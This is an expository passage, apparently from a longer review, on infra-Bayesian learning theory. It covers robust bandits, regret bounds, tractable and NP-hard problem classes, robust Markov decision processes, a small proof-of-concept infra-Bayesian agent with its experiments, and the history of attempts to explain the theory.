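Kosoy also requires a condition called transversality. In the example, it means that the lines must cut into the disc at no less than some minimum angle. The learner sees only noisy outcomes, so it never knows a line exactly, and small errors matter more when the line barely touches the disc. If it mistakes the line y₁ = 0.6 for y₁ = 0.59, its estimate of the worst case, the lowest y₂, moves only from −0.8 to about −0.807. If it mistakes y₁ = 1, which touches the disc at a single point, for y₁ = 0.99, the estimate moves from 0 to about −0.14. A number S between 0 and 1 sets the minimum angle, and the regret bounds grow as S gets smaller.

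Under this condition, Kosoy's learner has regret of order √T. No learner can improve on this rate, because it is already the best possible for ordinary linear bandits, the special case where the outcome is the reward and each hypothesis fixes its average exactly. Leaving part of the world unspecified therefore doesn't worsen the rate at which regret grows with T. The constants can still be worse, since they also depend on S.

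### Being optimistic about the adversary

Kosoy bases her algorithm on the well-known "upper confidence bound" methods. The learner estimates each arm's value optimistically and pulls the arm with the highest estimate. If that estimate is right, the arm is the best one. Otherwise, pulling it gives the learner evidence that lowers the estimate, which can happen only a limited number of times.

In a robust bandit, the learner is optimistic about what the adversary is able to do. Kosoy and Pathak explain this with a simplified learner, which keeps a set of combinations of arm and average outcome that it treats as possible. The set is small at first. The learner plays in blocks of n rounds and uses one arm throughout each block:

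- If the set contains no outcome at all for some arm, the learner picks that arm.
- Otherwise it works out the worst reward for each arm among the outcomes in the set, and picks the arm for which this is highest.
- At the end of the block it averages the outcomes. If the average isn't in the set, the learner enlarges the set to include it.

Each enlargement multiplies the volume of the set by at least a constant factor, which limits the number of enlargements to about log n. Even if the learner gets the lowest possible reward in those blocks, they add only about n log n to its regret. In all other blocks, the average outcome was already in the set, so the reward was at least the worst case the learner had calculated. That worst case was no lower than V*, apart from a noise error of about 1/√n, because the set contains almost nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. The total regret is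 therefore about n + T/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. Setting n to T^(2/3) makes the two terms about equal and gives regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is of order 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm achieves √T, or 1,000 here, again up to constants and logarithmic factors.

The learner may never discover everything the adversary could have done. If the adversary in the disc example always keeps y₂ above 0.5, the learner won't find out that y₂ could have been negative. Not knowing this does the learner no harm, because only the choices the adversary actually makes matter.

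### Which classes permit fast learning

Writing a separate proof for every class would be slow, so Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, look for a quantity that measures the difficulty of any class. Their setting is the robust bandit, but an "arm" can be a policy for a whole episode and an "outcome" can be everything that happens in it, so the setting includes reinforcement learning in episodes that each start afresh.

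They extend the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses. The idea behind it is that a good learner should in every round either earn nearly as much as possible or find out something useful. Let M̄ be the learner's current belief about what each arm does, and let p be the probabilities with which it picks its arms. The coefficient is

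min over p of max over M of { V_M − E_p[v_M(x)] }, where M must satisfy E_p[D²(M̄(x), M(x))] ≤ ε².

D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The condition on M selects the hypotheses that the learner could hardly distinguish from its own belief by playing p. The coefficient is the learner's regret per round under the worst of these hypotheses, when it chooses p to make that regret as small as possible.

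The lock from the first section, which opens after one of 1,048,576 sequences of turns, has a large coefficient. Suppose the learner believes that no sequence works and picks sequences at random. The hypothesis "this particular sequence works" disagrees with that belief in only one attempt in 1,048,576, so the average squared distance is 1/1,048,576. For any larger ε², the two count as indistinguishable, and the regret per attempt is nearly 1 if the hypothesis is true. Noticing a squared distance of ε² takes about 1/ε² rounds, so the learner needs around a million attempts.

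With credal sets, the distance has to be asymmetric. If the learner believes that arm A gives a reward with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the loose hypothesis is at distance 0 from that belief, because it allows everything the belief allows. If the learner instead believes the loose hypothesis, the tight one is at a positive distance from its belief. Although evidence can refute the tight hypothesis, anything that fits the tight hypothesis also fits the loose one. Appel and Kosoy also measure regret against the reward that the learner expects under its belief, and they soften the cut-off at ε², so that a hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance still counts, with half its weight.

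The upper bound comes from an algorithm that estimates what the arms do and then picks the p that minimises the coefficient. Accurate estimates are enough for ordinary hypotheses, but with partial hypotheses an estimate can fit the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If the loose hypothesis is true, for example, the estimate "A pays with probability 0.9" fits it even while A is paying with probability 0.4. Averaging past outcomes doesn't solve this. If A pays with probability 0.9 in the first half of a long game and 0.4 in the second, a running average overestimates it by an average of about 0.35 per round over the second half. Appel and Kosoy instead take their estimates from a simulated prediction market, much like the one in Kosoy's 2017 forecaster, where gamblers profit from any systematic error.

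The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, and the lower bound is weaker than the one for ordinary hypotheses. Together they still determine which hypothesis classes have a learner whose regret is at most of order T^(1−α) for some α above 0, but they don't generally determine the best exponent.

Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two cases. One is linear robust bandits, where they keep the √T rate but make the bound proportional to the dimension Z of the class, rather than to Z² as in Kosoy's earlier bound. With 20 dimensions, this factor falls from 400 to 20.

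The other case is reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where the adversary picks the distribution of the next state from a credal set. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after T episodes is at most of order H√(S³AT), compared with H²(SAT²)^(1/3) in earlier work. The new bound grows more slowly with T but faster with the number of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A/H⁶. With 3 actions and 10 steps per episode, this threshold is 30 episodes for 10 states and 300 million for 100 states. The algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

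Such hypotheses are useful even when the world follows fixed probabilities. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* explains how an agent can merge many states into one and use a credal set to represent the details inside the merged state. The agent gives up some reward in the worst case but keeps a guarantee that holds in the full world. Appel and Kosoy have a similar use in mind for a household robot. Fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles, but it needs credal sets to model the people around it, especially because they react to what it has done before.

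### Predictions with several answers

Partial hypotheses also make sense without probabilities or rewards. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) considers a learner that labels one case after another and may predict several labels for each. Each hypothesis specifies which labels are allowed for each case. A prediction is a mistake if it leaves out the label that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis doesn't allow. The second condition stops the learner from avoiding mistakes by predicting every label each time.

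She proves that for any class of hypotheses, the lowest achievable number of mistakes in N rounds stays constant, grows like √N, or grows like N, up to logarithmic factors.

A game with boxes of coloured balls shows how all three can arise. In each round, someone points at one of many boxes, the learner names the colours that could come out, and then a red or green ball comes out.

- **Constant.** One unknown box can yield either colour and all the others yield only red. The learner says "red" until a green ball appears. That is its only mistake, because it then knows which box is the exception.
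- **Order √N.** One unknown box yields only red and all the others can yield either colour. If the learner says "red or green" about the exceptional box, it makes a mistake, but a red ball doesn't reveal this. In a game of 10,000 rounds, the learner can say "red or green" for the first 100 balls from each box, and after that say "red" if the box has never yielded green. It makes at most 100 mistakes on the exceptional box. On any other box it makes at most one, and only after 100 red balls, so this happens with fewer than 100 boxes. The total is below 200.
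- **Order N.** Each box has a single colour, no rule connects the boxes, and every round uses a new one. Naming both colours is always a mistake, and naming one is a guess.

No strategy does much better in the √N case. An opponent can use 100 boxes for up to 100 rounds each. Each box yields red until the learner first says "red" alone. The opponent then produces a green ball and moves on to the next box. If the learner never says "red" alone about some box, that box may be the exceptional one, and the learner has made 100 mistakes on it. Either way, the learner makes at least 100 mistakes. Randomising can reduce this number only by a constant factor.

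Kosoy mentions recommendation algorithms as a natural application, since a user may be happy with any of several items and choose among them unpredictably. There is no rate between √N and N, so a class that is too hard for √N has no useful guarantee.

### The best arm in hindsight

The bounds on reward all compare the learner with V*, which can be far below the reward that was available. Suppose arm A gives a reward with probability 0.9 in two of every three rounds and 0.4 in the third. Then the tight hypothesis is false, the loose one is true, and V* is 0.5. A learner that always pulls B has no regret, although always pulling A would have earned about 0.73 per round.

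The theory of adversarial bandits uses a more demanding benchmark, the best single arm in hindsight, and makes no assumption about how rewards depend on the past. For K arms, the best possible regret is again of order √(KT). In the example, a good adversarial learner would average nearly 0.73. It would also meet the robust guarantee, because the arm with the highest value would have earned at least V* on average in every round, so the best arm in hindsight earns at least T V*. Partial hypotheses are unnecessary if there are only a few arms and the goal is to do as well as the best of them.

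They become useful when there are too many arms to try. Adversarial learners can handle infinitely many arms if the reward in each round is a linear function of the arm. The reward isn't linear in the disc example, because the adversary can choose y₂ differently for every arm. The adversary could make only one of the infinitely many arms pay well, and no learner could be expected to find it. Matching the best arm in hindsight is then impossible, but V* remains attainable.

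The same difficulty is more serious in reinforcement learning. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier theorem that for some problems with credal sets, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The lock example shows why measuring regret against V* avoids this. If a hypothesis lets the adversary choose the combination, no sequence of turns guarantees any reward, so V* is 0 and a learner that never opens the lock has no regret. If each combination is a separate hypothesis, V* is 1 and the learner again needs about a million attempts. Moving a feature of the world from the list of hypotheses into the credal set therefore makes the class easier to learn but weakens the guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that their benchmark is easier to meet than one based on hindsight.

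The agnostic methods from the first section have the same problem because they also compare the learner with the best strategy in a class. Another approach accepts false hypotheses but adds a fixed amount of regret per round, proportional to the error of the best hypothesis. According to Appel and Kosoy, this usually requires a hypothesis that is nearly right in every state, while realistic approximations tend to be good in some situations and fail badly in others. A partial hypothesis can describe the first kind of situation exactly and leave the second unspecified.

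A learner can also raise its benchmark by adding more specific hypotheses. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under all of them earns at least nearly the highest of their values. If A had paid with probability 0.7 or above in every round, the tight hypothesis would also have been true, and the learner would have averaged at least about 0.7. Robust bandit hypotheses can't describe the three-round pattern, because they give an arm the same credal set in every round, but a hypothesis with three states can. Its best policy pulls A twice and then B once, which earns about 0.77 per round, more than the best single arm. Which benchmark is higher therefore depends on whether the learner's hypothesis class contains the right regularity.

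### Low regret and foolish behaviour

In *Performance guarantees*, David Matolcsi concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners are "pretty weak", though he thinks the theory may bring the problem closer to a solution. His technical objection is that a policy can have low regret under every hypothesis and still behave absurdly in a world that none of them describes well. He discusses his broader doubts in a companion post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*.

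An ordinary learner loses 1 in each round that it touches a hot stove and nothing in the other rounds. In every round it also sees a 0 or a 1, which has no effect on its losses. All its hypotheses are ordinary bandits, where the chance of a 1 depends only on its latest action. Its policy is to touch the stove for as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and never again after the first exception. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the learner touches the stove twice on average, and under every hypothesis the expected number of touches is less than three. Its regret per round therefore tends to 0, so the policy learns this class of hypotheses. But if the observations really do alternate forever, the learner never stops touching the stove.

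Partial hypotheses only narrow this gap. In the weather example from the third section, a hypothesis that accounts for most of the good days is enough to rule out the policy of touching the stove after good weather. Matolcsi recognizes this as an advantage over ordinary learners, which need a hypothesis that fits the whole sequence. But the learner still needs a class of hypotheses rich enough to account for most of the good things that happen to it, and nobody has described such a class.

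One response is to require the policy to be optimal, not just to have low regret. Matolcsi shows that this works for ordinary hypotheses if the agent is sure that its actions don't affect its observations, and if at least one hypothesis gives every finite sequence of observations a nonzero probability. Touching the stove then lowers the agent's expected utility in every situation it could meet, so an optimal policy never does it. The argument fails if the agent suspects that its actions might affect its observations, as with the false promises in Morse code. Optimal policies are also usually impossible to compute, which is why most theorems are about low regret.

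Matolcsi finds the stove policy contrived and doubts that any sensible procedure would produce it. A learner that tries both actions at random times and sticks with the one that has the better average would soon leave the stove alone, even in the alternating world. His objection shows that a regret bound alone doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour, so one also has to examine how the agent learns. It doesn't show that the algorithms in these papers behave foolishly.

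## Computing the worst case: tractable classes and the first running agents

A regret bound limits how much a learner loses over a game, but not how long it computes between rounds. In a robust bandit, choosing the next arm can require finding the worst case for each of infinitely many arms. Kosoy's √T regret bound for linear robust bandits came with no guarantee on computing time. Kosoy and Pathak give such a guarantee for a subclass of these bandits and show that several slightly larger classes are intractable. A separate group has written a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it in simulations.

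Kosoy and Pathak call a learner efficient if its computing time grows at most polynomially with the number of rounds T and the length of the problem's description. Its regret must also be at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above 0. Only requiring regret to grow more slowly than T would let a learner delay its long calculations until the game had run long enough for them to fit within the time limit.

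### An ellipsoid of possible outcomes

They solve the linear class from the previous section, in which arms and outcomes both form balls. In the disc example, the reward is y₁ + y₂. Suppose the true hypothesis is y₁ = 0.6x. Then the best arm is x = 1, with a value of −0.2.

The learner writes each arm and its average outcome as a list of numbers, w = (1, x, y₁, y₂), where the 1 lets the equations include constants. All the lists that satisfy the true equations lie in one subspace, and the learner must learn enough about that subspace to choose good arms. If it saw exact averages, it could record each new direction as it appeared. But its averages are noisy, so it keeps an ellipsoid centred on zero that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in the others.

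The simpler of the two learners plays one arm for a block of n rounds, as described earlier. With n = 10,000, its ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 0.01. This is too small to contain any list that begins with a 1, so at first the learner has no possible outcome for any arm. Leaving noise aside, the game could then go as follows:

1. The learner plays an arbitrary arm, say x = 1, and the outcomes average (0.6, −0.8). It stretches the ellipsoid to reach just past (1, 1, 0.6, −0.8). The ellipsoid is now a needle.
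2. The needle contains no outcome for x = −1, so the learner plays that arm next. The outcomes average (−0.6, −0.8), and the ellipsoid becomes a thin plate.
3. The plate contains an outcome close to (0.6x, −0.8) for every arm x. The worst reward for each arm is therefore about 0.6x − 0.8, which is highest at x = 1, and the learner plays that arm.

After two blocks the learner has a good estimate even for arms it has never played, because a linear equation that holds at two arms also holds between them. The adversary can still surprise the learner, for instance by raising y₂ to 0.5 when the learner plays x = 1. The new average lies outside the plate, so the learner enlarges the ellipsoid again, but the surprise has only increased its reward.

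The ellipsoid is the set of all w with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1, where V is a matrix. To include a new average w, the learner replaces V with V + wwᵀ. If w lay outside the ellipsoid, this more than doubles the determinant of V, which is why the number of enlargements is only of order log n. The learner's regret of order T^(2/3) depends on this bound.

Finding the worst outcome in the ellipsoid for a given arm is an easy convex problem, but choosing the arm whose worst outcome is best is harder. Kosoy and Pathak turn the minimum over outcomes into a maximum over an extra vector z. They let one copy of w range over the outcomes in the ball and another over the ellipsoid, and add a term that weights the difference between the copies by z. Every z gives a lower bound on the true worst case, and the best bound equals it or comes arbitrarily close. The learner can then search for the arm x and the vector z together.

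This joint problem is quadratic but not convex, because it multiplies x by z. It has only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the balls have. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that one can solve such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed and one of them describes an ellipsoid. Balls are convenient because a single quadratic constraint describes a ball in any number of dimensions, whereas a cube needs more constraints with every added dimension.

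### Ending a block early

The simpler learner finishes its 10,000 rounds even if the first few outcomes already show that its picture was wrong. The improved learner can stop sooner. It no longer treats outcomes outside the ellipsoid as impossible, but gives each combination of arm and outcome a penalty p = wᵀV⁻¹w, which is 1 on the ellipsoid's surface and 4 at twice that distance from the centre. The score of an arm is the smallest value of

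reward + λp

over all outcomes in the ball, where λ is a fixed number. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. It ends the block at the first round n for which np is at least 1, and then adds nwwᵀ to V.

Up to logarithmic factors, the regret over a block of n rounds is at most about λ + n/λ. The determinant of V at least doubles with every completed block, so the number of blocks is of order log T. Total regret is therefore at most about λ log T + T/λ, and setting λ to √T makes this of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. The learner again finds the highest-scoring arm by solving a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints, now six, so it runs in polynomial time.

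The disc example shows the effect on the blocks. V starts as the identity matrix, and p is at least 1 for every possible w, so the first block lasts a single round. If the learner kept playing x = 1 and kept seeing (0.6, −0.8), the next blocks would last 2, 4, 8 and 16 rounds, and the first 20 blocks would cover more than a million rounds. An unfamiliar outcome has a large penalty and ends a block almost at once. By contrast, the simpler learner spends 10,000 rounds on every arm it tries.

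Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly on their own, then gave their notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. They also had language models draft the proofs in the appendix, which they revised over several rounds. The appendix gives the full argument, so readers can check it without trusting the model.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound isn't useful at ordinary scales. With the constants in the proof, the bound for the disc example is larger than the worst possible regret until the game has lasted trillions of rounds. Constants like these often reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of the algorithm, and the learner may do far better in practice. But Kosoy and Pathak report no simulations, so there are no measurements to compare with the bound.

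### Small changes that make the problem intractable

The result also depends heavily on the shapes involved. Kosoy and Pathak show that several variations on the linear class are NP-hard, which means they are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Their proofs mainly concern planning, the problem of finding the best arm when the true hypothesis is known. If planning is intractable, so is learning, because an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. One could simulate a game in which the adversary always makes the choice that is worst for the learner among those the known hypothesis allows, let the learner play, and take the arm from a randomly chosen round. If the learner's regret per round is small, that arm is probably close to the best.

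Planning becomes NP-hard after any one of these changes:

- The outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball.
- The arms form a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations may depend on the arm, even though arms and outcomes still form balls.

The proof for the cube turns a network problem into a bandit. The problem is to divide the network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An arm gives every point a number between −1 and 1. An outcome has one coordinate for each link and a final coordinate for the reward. The hypothesis makes each link's coordinate proportional to the difference between the numbers at its two ends. Because the whole outcome must fit inside a ball, large link coordinates limit how far the adversary can lower the reward. The best arm therefore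 makes the differences as large as possible by giving one group of points −1 and the other 1, and this division solves the network problem. For three points that are all joined to one another, the best arm separates one point from the other two and is worth about −0.972, while an arm that puts all three in one group is worth −1.

A problem can be easy even if its set of arms has corners. If the arms form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, the learner can ignore every arm except the corners, because playing the corners at random does at least as well as any arm in between. A simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 corners, so a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, such as Exp3, is efficient. A cube has 2^d corners, which is too many for this approach when d is large.

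The third change shows that the difficulty doesn't always come from worst-case reasoning. In the problem Kosoy and Pathak construct for it, each arm has only one possible average outcome, so the adversary can't affect the expected reward, but finding the best arm is still hard. The proofs, like all NP-hardness results, concern the hardest cases, so a method that works on most practical problems may still exist.

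Many of these problems are hard at the planning stage, but learning can be hard even for an agent with a fast planner. Kosoy and Pathak show this with an example that can be pictured as a game about a party with 50 guests. Each hypothesis specifies ten guests who all know one another and leaves open who else knows whom. In each round the learner names ten guests and then sees a complete list of who knows whom. Its reward is the share of the 45 pairs among its ten guests who know each other.

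Planning is trivial, because a learner that knew the hypothesis would name the ten guests in it and be sure of a reward of 1. But if the adversary shows the same list every time, any ten guests on it who all know one another could be the hidden group, so the learner has to find such a group itself to keep its regret low. There are about 10 billion groups of ten to consider, and the general problem is NP-hard. The first round gives the learner all the data it will ever get, so the difficulty is computational, unlike in the lock example, where the learner lacked data.

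### Robust Markov decision processes

Since the mid-2000s, researchers in operations research and computer science have studied worst-case planning for problems where an action changes the situation the agent faces next. Their basic model is the Markov decision process, a world with a fixed list of states in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst member of the set.

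This problem is NP-hard if the set can take any form. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), even working out the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, and every optimal policy may have to randomise and remember the past. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds that the problem is NP-hard even if the set is convex.

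Most researchers therefore assume that the set is rectangular, the property that also made it safe to condition each distribution separately. In the strictest version, called (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary picks the transition probabilities for each state and action independently. The agent can then work backwards, using the worst-case values of later states to find the best action in earlier ones. At least one optimal policy takes the same action every time it reaches a given state.

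*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example of how this assumption can weaken an agent's guarantees. From a starting state, the agent moves to either a good state, with reward 1, or a bad state, with reward 0, and then returns to the start. One action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Suppose the agent knows nothing about p. If it chooses an action by tossing a fair coin, it reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. But an (s, a)-rectangular set doesn't include the link between the two actions, so the adversary can make both lead to the bad state, and no policy can guarantee a reward above 0. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows links between actions in the same state. It preserves many of the convenient properties, though the best policy may have to randomise.

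Rectangularity doesn't guarantee a fast calculation. The usual method, policy iteration, repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, considers sets of all distributions within a certain distance of a central one. He proves that policy iteration takes few steps if the evaluations are available, and that evaluation is efficient for two ways of measuring distance. He finds that evaluation is hard for some others.

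*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* calls the infra-Bayesian counterpart a supra-MDP, which has a credal set over next states for every state and action. Planning with a single known supra-MDP is much the same problem as planning in a rectangular robust process. The theory adds a class of such hypotheses, a standard for learning which of them hold, and hypotheses under which the environment responds to the policy. It does not yet have an efficient learner for these hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak leave open whether their methods would carry over to the reinforcement learning problems that Appel and Kosoy studied.

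### Storing a belief by its corners

The first running agent deals with much simpler problems, which have finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Manish Aryal and fourteen co-authors describe it in a workshop paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, and call it the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner.

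An infradistribution is an infinite set, so a program can't store it all. Aryal and colleagues store only the extremal minimal points, which are the corners of the part of the set that determines the lower expectations. The value of a payoff changes linearly along any straight line through the set, so its minimum always occurs at a corner. For Ellsberg's urn, where the share of blue balls is unknown, the program needs to store only two corners, one with no blue balls and one with no green balls.

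Updating also creates no new corners. The raw update changes both the measure and the offset linearly, so a point midway between two corners stays midway between them. The program therefore updates the points it has and rescales them. It stores each arm's history as two numbers, how often the agent pulled it and how often it gave a reward, because the order of the results doesn't matter in an ordinary bandit.

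The program builds its beliefs in three ways. A single a-measure represents a hypothesis with no Knightian uncertainty. A classical mixture averages several beliefs with weights, like a Bayesian prior. A Knightian mixture combines them without weights and leaves the choice to Murphy. The program can nest these mixtures in any order. At every step the agent evaluates a list of candidate policies, including random ones, and follows the one with the highest lower expectation.

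This method is exact, but it doesn't reduce the size of large problems. If each of 20 arms has its own interval of possible probabilities, the set of combinations has 2^20 corners, more than a million. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program works only for small hypothesis spaces.

### Four experiments

The first experiment checks the code. The infra-Bayesian agent starts with a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses and weights as an ordinary Bayesian agent, and both play four two-armed bandits with the same random numbers. Their choices and regrets match exactly, as expected, because with only one a-measure there is nothing to minimise over.

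The second experiment introduces Knightian uncertainty. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change every round for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the worst cases, 0.3 and 0.4, and always pulls arm 2. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one corner of the permitted range. An agent that is certain of 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 always pulls arm 1. If the true probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8, its expected reward is 0.5 per round below that of the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's shortfall is never more than 0.3 per round. But as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian who gave equal weight to everything in the range would expect 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, and would also always pull arm 2.

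The third experiment is Newcomb's problem with the payoffs used earlier and a predictor whose accuracy ranges from 0.5 to 1. The agent switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.55, the threshold worked out earlier, where every policy earns the same. However, the program starts with the full payoff table, the predictor's accuracy, and the way the prediction depends on its policy, so it has nothing to learn. Any agent that used this information to compare whole policies would do equally well, with or without sets of distributions.

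The fourth experiment, the trap bandit, is the most informative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm is also a trap that occasionally makes the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. Some of them are greedy and always pull the arm that currently looks best. The others use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting as if it were true.

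| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Agent's prior chance of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.99 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 |
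| 0.01 | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit a game of 100 rounds in which the trap has a 1 per cent chance of springing on each pull. Pulling the trapped arm then yields 9.6 less on average than pulling the other arm, and pulling the worse arm in a safe world yields 0.4 less than pulling the better one. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the trapped arm once, while the greedy Bayesian with the bad prior pulls it about 63 times, because a trap that springs so rarely looks safe for a long time. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulls the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds.

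The medians for safe worlds leave out the rare disasters. One world in a hundred is still risky, and a greedy Bayesian would lose about 600 in it, adding about 6 to its average regret. This addition is far below the infra-Bayesian agent's loss of nearly 40.

### Does the agent outperform classical methods?

The title's claim is true in a narrow sense. An agent that maximises its worst case should have a better worst case than one that doesn't, and in these experiments it does. But its large margin in the trap bandit comes from comparing it with a greedy Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong. With the correct prior, the Bayesian does as well as the worst-case agent in risky worlds and much better in safe ones.

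The prior doesn't have to be close to correct. Suppose that in a risky world, catastrophes reduce the average reward from pulling the trapped arm by 10. A greedy Bayesian that has identified the better arm will then avoid the trapped arm whenever it gives a risky world a probability above 0.04, since 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.3. A designer worried about traps could choose a prior of 0.05 or 0.5. With the infra-Bayesian agent, the designer doesn't have to choose this probability, but the agent treats every world as risky. If it gave "safe" and "risky" separate weights, as the theory allows, it would be an ordinary Bayesian in this problem.

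The trap bandit also doesn't test the problem that motivated the theory. Even the badly mistaken Bayesian gives the true kind of world a probability of 0.01, so its prior contains a grain of truth, and it would learn to avoid the trap in a long enough game. A better test would use a world that fits some partial hypothesis but no Bayesian hypothesis in the class, such as the guessing game with its unpredictable odd bits.

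The choice of rivals also matters, because all of them are Bayesian agents and none is a worst-case method from another tradition. A robust planner given the same intervals would also pull arm 2. Aryal and colleagues distinguish their agent from such planners by its a-measures, its update rule and its ability to handle policy-dependent environments, but none of these changes what the agent does in the interval bandit.

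According to the paper, the agent's regret is still linear, meaning that it keeps losing a fixed amount per round. The paper measures this loss against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which is a harder standard than the V* of the previous section. Suppose that in every round of the interval bandit, arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. An agent that always pulls arm 2 loses 0.3 per round by the paper's standard, but has no regret relative to V*, which is 0.4.

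Aryal and colleagues defend the agent's refusal to switch by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward. But with only two arms, an adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3 also meets the robust guarantee in the long run, as the previous section explained. If arm 1 kept giving a reward with probability 0.7, Exp3 would eventually be rewarded nearly that often.

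## Why infra-Bayesianism has been hard to explain

Aryal and colleagues' program, which gave people a small infra-Bayesian agent to experiment with, came six years after the theory. Until then, people who wanted to understand the theory had to read the mathematics or somebody's account of it, and many gave up. Several authors have tried to write an account that readers would finish. The questions under their posts show fairly clearly where people get lost.

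### The original sequence and its first guides

In 2020, Diffractor and Vanessa warned that their sequence had "the math textbook issue", meaning that its new concepts built on one another and nobody could absorb them all in one sitting. They organised a group reading on a chat server where people could ask them questions. *Infra-Bayesianism* follows a short introduction with a post on "inframeasure theory", and discusses decisions only in the post after that. One reviewer called the sequence a favourite among that year's work on the foundations of agency, adding "I say this without actually understanding it".

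Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, published a guide to the infra-Bayesianism sequence in January 2021. He thought Kosoy and Appel gave good intuitions for all their ideas, and he blamed the difficulty on the theory's complexity and on links to earlier research that they mentioned briefly or not at all. His guide explains those links and then follows one path through the sequence to Newcomb's problem.

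Shimi also simplified the mathematics. The sequence allows infinitely many outcomes, which requires functional analysis, roughly linear algebra in infinitely many dimensions. Shimi, who had trouble with this himself, pointed out that if histories have a limited length, an a-measure is a list of numbers. In Ellsberg's urn, the a-measures after the announcement "not green" are the lists (1/3, x, 0, 2/3 − x). The first three numbers are the amounts on red, blue and green, and the last is the offset. To value a bet on blue, one multiplies each list term by term with (0, 1, 0, 1) and adds the results, which gives x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3. The lower expectation is the smallest such sum over all the lists.

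In March of the same year, Filan (2021) interviewed Kosoy for AXRP. He meant the interview to give context for the sequence, not replace it. It helped some people who had got nowhere with the posts. Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research for a newsletter, said it finally allowed him to summarise the sequence. In one of Shah's explanations of the idea, the agent starts from knowing nothing about its environment and adds only the details it does know. When Filan interviewed Kosoy again in 2022, this time about physicalism, they still had to start with the basics.

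Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* applies the update rule to one concrete infradistribution, which he offered as his "best guess of what is going on". He found that if the agent cares a lot about things its earlier observations made unlikely, its updates become extremely sensitive to outliers.

### Bouncing off

In March 2022, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain the theory, which he thought was very promising but had a "communication problem". Several people had told him that they had "bounced off" the existing texts, and he was tempted to call this a near-universal experience. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't apply the ideas confidently in his own research. Applicants had to be able to understand all the mathematics, mainly topology, functional analysis,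 measure theory and convex analysis. Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed the advertisement on to a forum for category theorists and said that only a few people could follow some of the advanced frameworks in AI safety.

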